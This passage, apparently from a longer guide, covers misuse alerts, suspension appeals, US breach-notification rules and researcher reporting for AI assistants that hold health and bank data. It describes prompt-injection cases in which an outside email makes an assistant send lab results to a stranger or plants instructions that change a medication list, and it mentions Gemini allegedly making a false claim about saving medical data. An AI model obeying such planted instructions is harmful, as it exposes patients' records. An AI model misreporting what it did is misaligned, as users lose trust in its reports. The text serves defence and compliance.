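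Ending all sessions would not stop a partner who knows the passcode, because they can sign in again. The provider should let the user report this privately and set up a new sign-in method that the partner does not control.

### Wrongful suspension and appeals

An alert can be correct about an attack even when the account holder wasn't responsible. Suppose strangers caused 40 of the 45 real attempts among the 1,045 daily alerts. Then only five alerts, fewer than one in 200, involve a user who did anything wrong. A provider that treated every alert as proof of guilt would suspend those five attackers along with 40 victims and about 1,000 other innocent people.

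Suspending a victim's account could cut off the access history just when they need it to find out what leaked, and a carer could lose a medication list. If the provider has to suspend an account, it should let the user download their own data after a fresh identity check, unless there is strong evidence that someone else controls the account. It should also keep the evidence until any appeal is over, since deleting it could make a mistaken suspension impossible to correct.

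The user needs to know roughly what the provider thinks happened. If the provider writes "Your account tried to open another patient's records on December 3" rather than just "You violated our policies," an innocent user can explain that a relative had the phone, or that they were managing their mother's care. The provider can say which actions it objects to without revealing the detector's exact rules, which would help an attacker.

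Someone who did not make the original decision should handle the appeal and check the log as well as the first reviewer's summary. This is especially important in cases of suspected coordinated misuse like those Clio finds, because an innocent user whose conversations happen to resemble the others has no single message to explain. Clio's groups can include people who have done nothing wrong, so Anthropic does not currently act automatically on them alone.

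Providers should count successful appeals and use them to correct the detector. A low number would not prove that the original decisions were right, since some innocent people will give up or open an account elsewhere.

### When US law requires notice

HIPAA seldom covers consumer assistants, so a user whose lab results leak has to rely on other laws. The main one is the Health Breach Notification Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. It covers companies outside HIPAA that offer a "personal health record", companies that exchange data with such a record, and the service providers of both.

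The FTC defines a personal health record as an electronic record of identifiable health information that can draw on multiple sources and is managed mainly for the individual. An assistant that combines hospital records with data from a watch appears to fit this definition. A breach occurs when someone acquires unsecured health information without the person's authorisation. The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) makes clear that this includes unauthorised disclosure by the company, even if no hacking is involved. The first cases under the rule, in 2023, were against GoodRx, a prescription-discount company, and the maker of Premom, an ovulation-tracking app.

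Financial data come under a different rule, the FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2023), known as the Safeguards Rule. It has required financial institutions to report certain breaches since May 13, 2024. According to the law firm Wilson Elser, the rule applies to institutions not overseen by another regulator.

| | Health Breach Notification Rule | Safeguards Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
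| What triggers it | Unauthorised acquisition of one person's unsecured health information | Unauthorised acquisition of unencrypted information about at least 500 consumers |
| Telling the people affected | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery | No duty under this rule, though state law may require it |
| Telling the FTC | At the same time if at least 500 people are affected, otherwise within 60 days after the end of the year | As soon as possible, and within 30 days of discovery |
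| Telling the media | Within 60 days if at least 500 residents of one state are affected | No duty under this rule |

If someone takes one user's lab results and bank transactions, the health rule may require the provider to tell that user, but the Safeguards Rule requires no notice. For a larger financial breach, the FTC publishes the provider's report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Updates Safeguards Rule with Data Breach Notification Requirement* (2023).

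Companies have at most 60 days to tell those affected, but the FTC says a company that has gathered the necessary facts after 30 days should not wait until the 60th. Each violation of the health rule can cost a company up to $53,088.

### Doubtful cases for AI assistants

The law is harder to apply when the user approved the transfer without understanding it. For example, they may have clicked "Allow" to send lab results to a stranger whom the prompt described as their cardiologist. In earlier commentary, the FTC said that sharing is authorised only if it fits the company's disclosures and the individual's reasonable expectations. Sharing approved through a misleading prompt probably fails that test. The company would have a better argument that the sharing was authorised if the prompt showed the real address and the exact data.

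It is also unclear how much of a general assistant counts as a health record. The stranger might take a clinic's letter from the user's mailbox, or a list of payments to a cancer centre, without using the hospital connector. The FTC says a fitness app can fall under the rule even for customers who never connect a tracker, because the app is technically able to draw on several sources. The same reasoning might cover ChatGPT users who have connected nothing, but the FTC's examples are health and fitness products, and a court might not apply that reasoning to a general assistant.

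For bank data, the first question is whether the AI company counts as a financial institution under the Safeguards Rule, which covers some non-banks, such as mortgage brokers and tax preparers. The case for coverage is stronger for a feature that estimates a user's taxes, which somewhat resembles tax preparation, than for one that only displays bank transactions. Companies that supply the data may have their own duties.

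Encryption would usually not excuse the provider in the running example. Both rules exempt properly encrypted data, but an assistant that emails a lab result to a stranger sends it in readable form. Under the Safeguards Rule, stolen encrypted files can count as unencrypted if the thief also obtained the key, according to JD Supra.

Blocked attempts are easier to review if the log is good. When the assistant opens the lab results but the software stops the email, no outsider has acquired anything. But under both rules, unauthorised access creates a presumption that the data was acquired. Under the health rule, the company can rebut this by showing that nobody took the data or could reasonably have taken it. A provider that logs emails but not name lookups might be unable to show this.

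Under the health rule, the 60 days start when someone at the company knows about the breach or reasonably should have known. If a correct alert sits unread for three weeks among thousands of false ones, it is unclear whether the provider has discovered the breach. The provider could argue that a 4% chance that an alert is correct is not knowledge, while the FTC could reply that a competent company would have reviewed the alert sooner. A provider should not assume that it can delay the deadline by understaffing its review team.

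### Writing the notice and repairing the damage

A notice under the health rule has to explain what happened, when it happened and when the company found out, if the dates are known. It must also identify or describe who acquired the data, list the kinds of information involved, suggest protective steps, explain what the company is doing and give at least two ways to make contact. An invented opening:

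```
On December 7, an email from an outside sender caused your assistant
to send 12 lab results, dated 2016 to 2026, to
records@clinic-results.example. We found this on December 9.
We do not know who controls that address.
```

This is much more useful than "some of your information may have been affected", because the user can look up the 12 results and decide whom to warn. A notice this specific is possible only if the log recorded the recipient and the number of items.

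A company that sends the notice by email must also use a text message, an in-app message or a banner. The second channel is useful because a stranger can fake a breach notice, perhaps with a link that asks for the user's password. An in-app message is harder to imitate, but it should not show a diagnosis on the lock screen, where a partner might read it.

Nobody can undo the disclosure of the results to the stranger, but the provider can remove planted memories, revoke access that the attacker might reuse, and correct any medication list the attack changed. It should test the repaired assistant with the original email and variations of it, then search older logs for earlier victims. If the flaw was in a connector, the connector's maker may have to fix it before the user can safely reconnect.

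The record-gathering company may discover the breach first. Under the health rule, a service provider has up to 60 days to notify its client, obtain an acknowledgement and identify the people affected. The client then has its own period in which to notify those people. Because the two periods could run one after the other, contracts between assistant providers and record-gathering companies should require much faster warning, ideally within a day or two.

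### Reports from outside researchers

An outside report can be more useful than thousands of automatic alerts, because a researcher can often show exactly how a flaw works. Radware found ZombieAgent and Cato found ReLeak, and both discoveries led to fixes for gaps that the affected companies' own defences had left open. A bug bounty encourages this work by paying for valid reports. Providers also need a free and simple reporting channel for users, who may notice a leak without being able to explain its cause.

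The rules should state what researchers may test and that the provider will not take legal action against those who comply. For a health assistant, researchers should use their own accounts with synthetic records. If they come across a real patient's data, they should stop, keep as little of it as possible and report it immediately. The access might still be a breach under the health rule, even if the researcher meant well, because the patient did not authorise it.

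Detectors can also flag researchers' tests as attacks. Registering test accounts beforehand would help reviewers avoid suspending them, but detectors should still monitor registered accounts, since an attacker could register one too.

If the programme defines security flaws narrowly, it can exclude reports that matter to patients. For example, when Gemini allegedly made a false claim about saving medical data, Google treated the report as product feedback. That division of work may be reasonable, as long as the product team investigates. But a planted instruction that changes a medication list should go to the security team even if no data leave the assistant.

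Fixes can take a long time. Microsoft closed the last of the three ReLeak exits on November 15, at least 87 days after Cato reported it. Publishing the details earlier could have helped attackers, but waiting left customers unaware of the risk. Researchers and companies commonly agree on a deadline for publishing, often around 90 days, with an earlier warning if someone is already using the flaw. In the meantime, the provider can switch off the affected feature, such as a connector that exposes lab results, and tell users why it is unavailable without explaining how to exploit the flaw.
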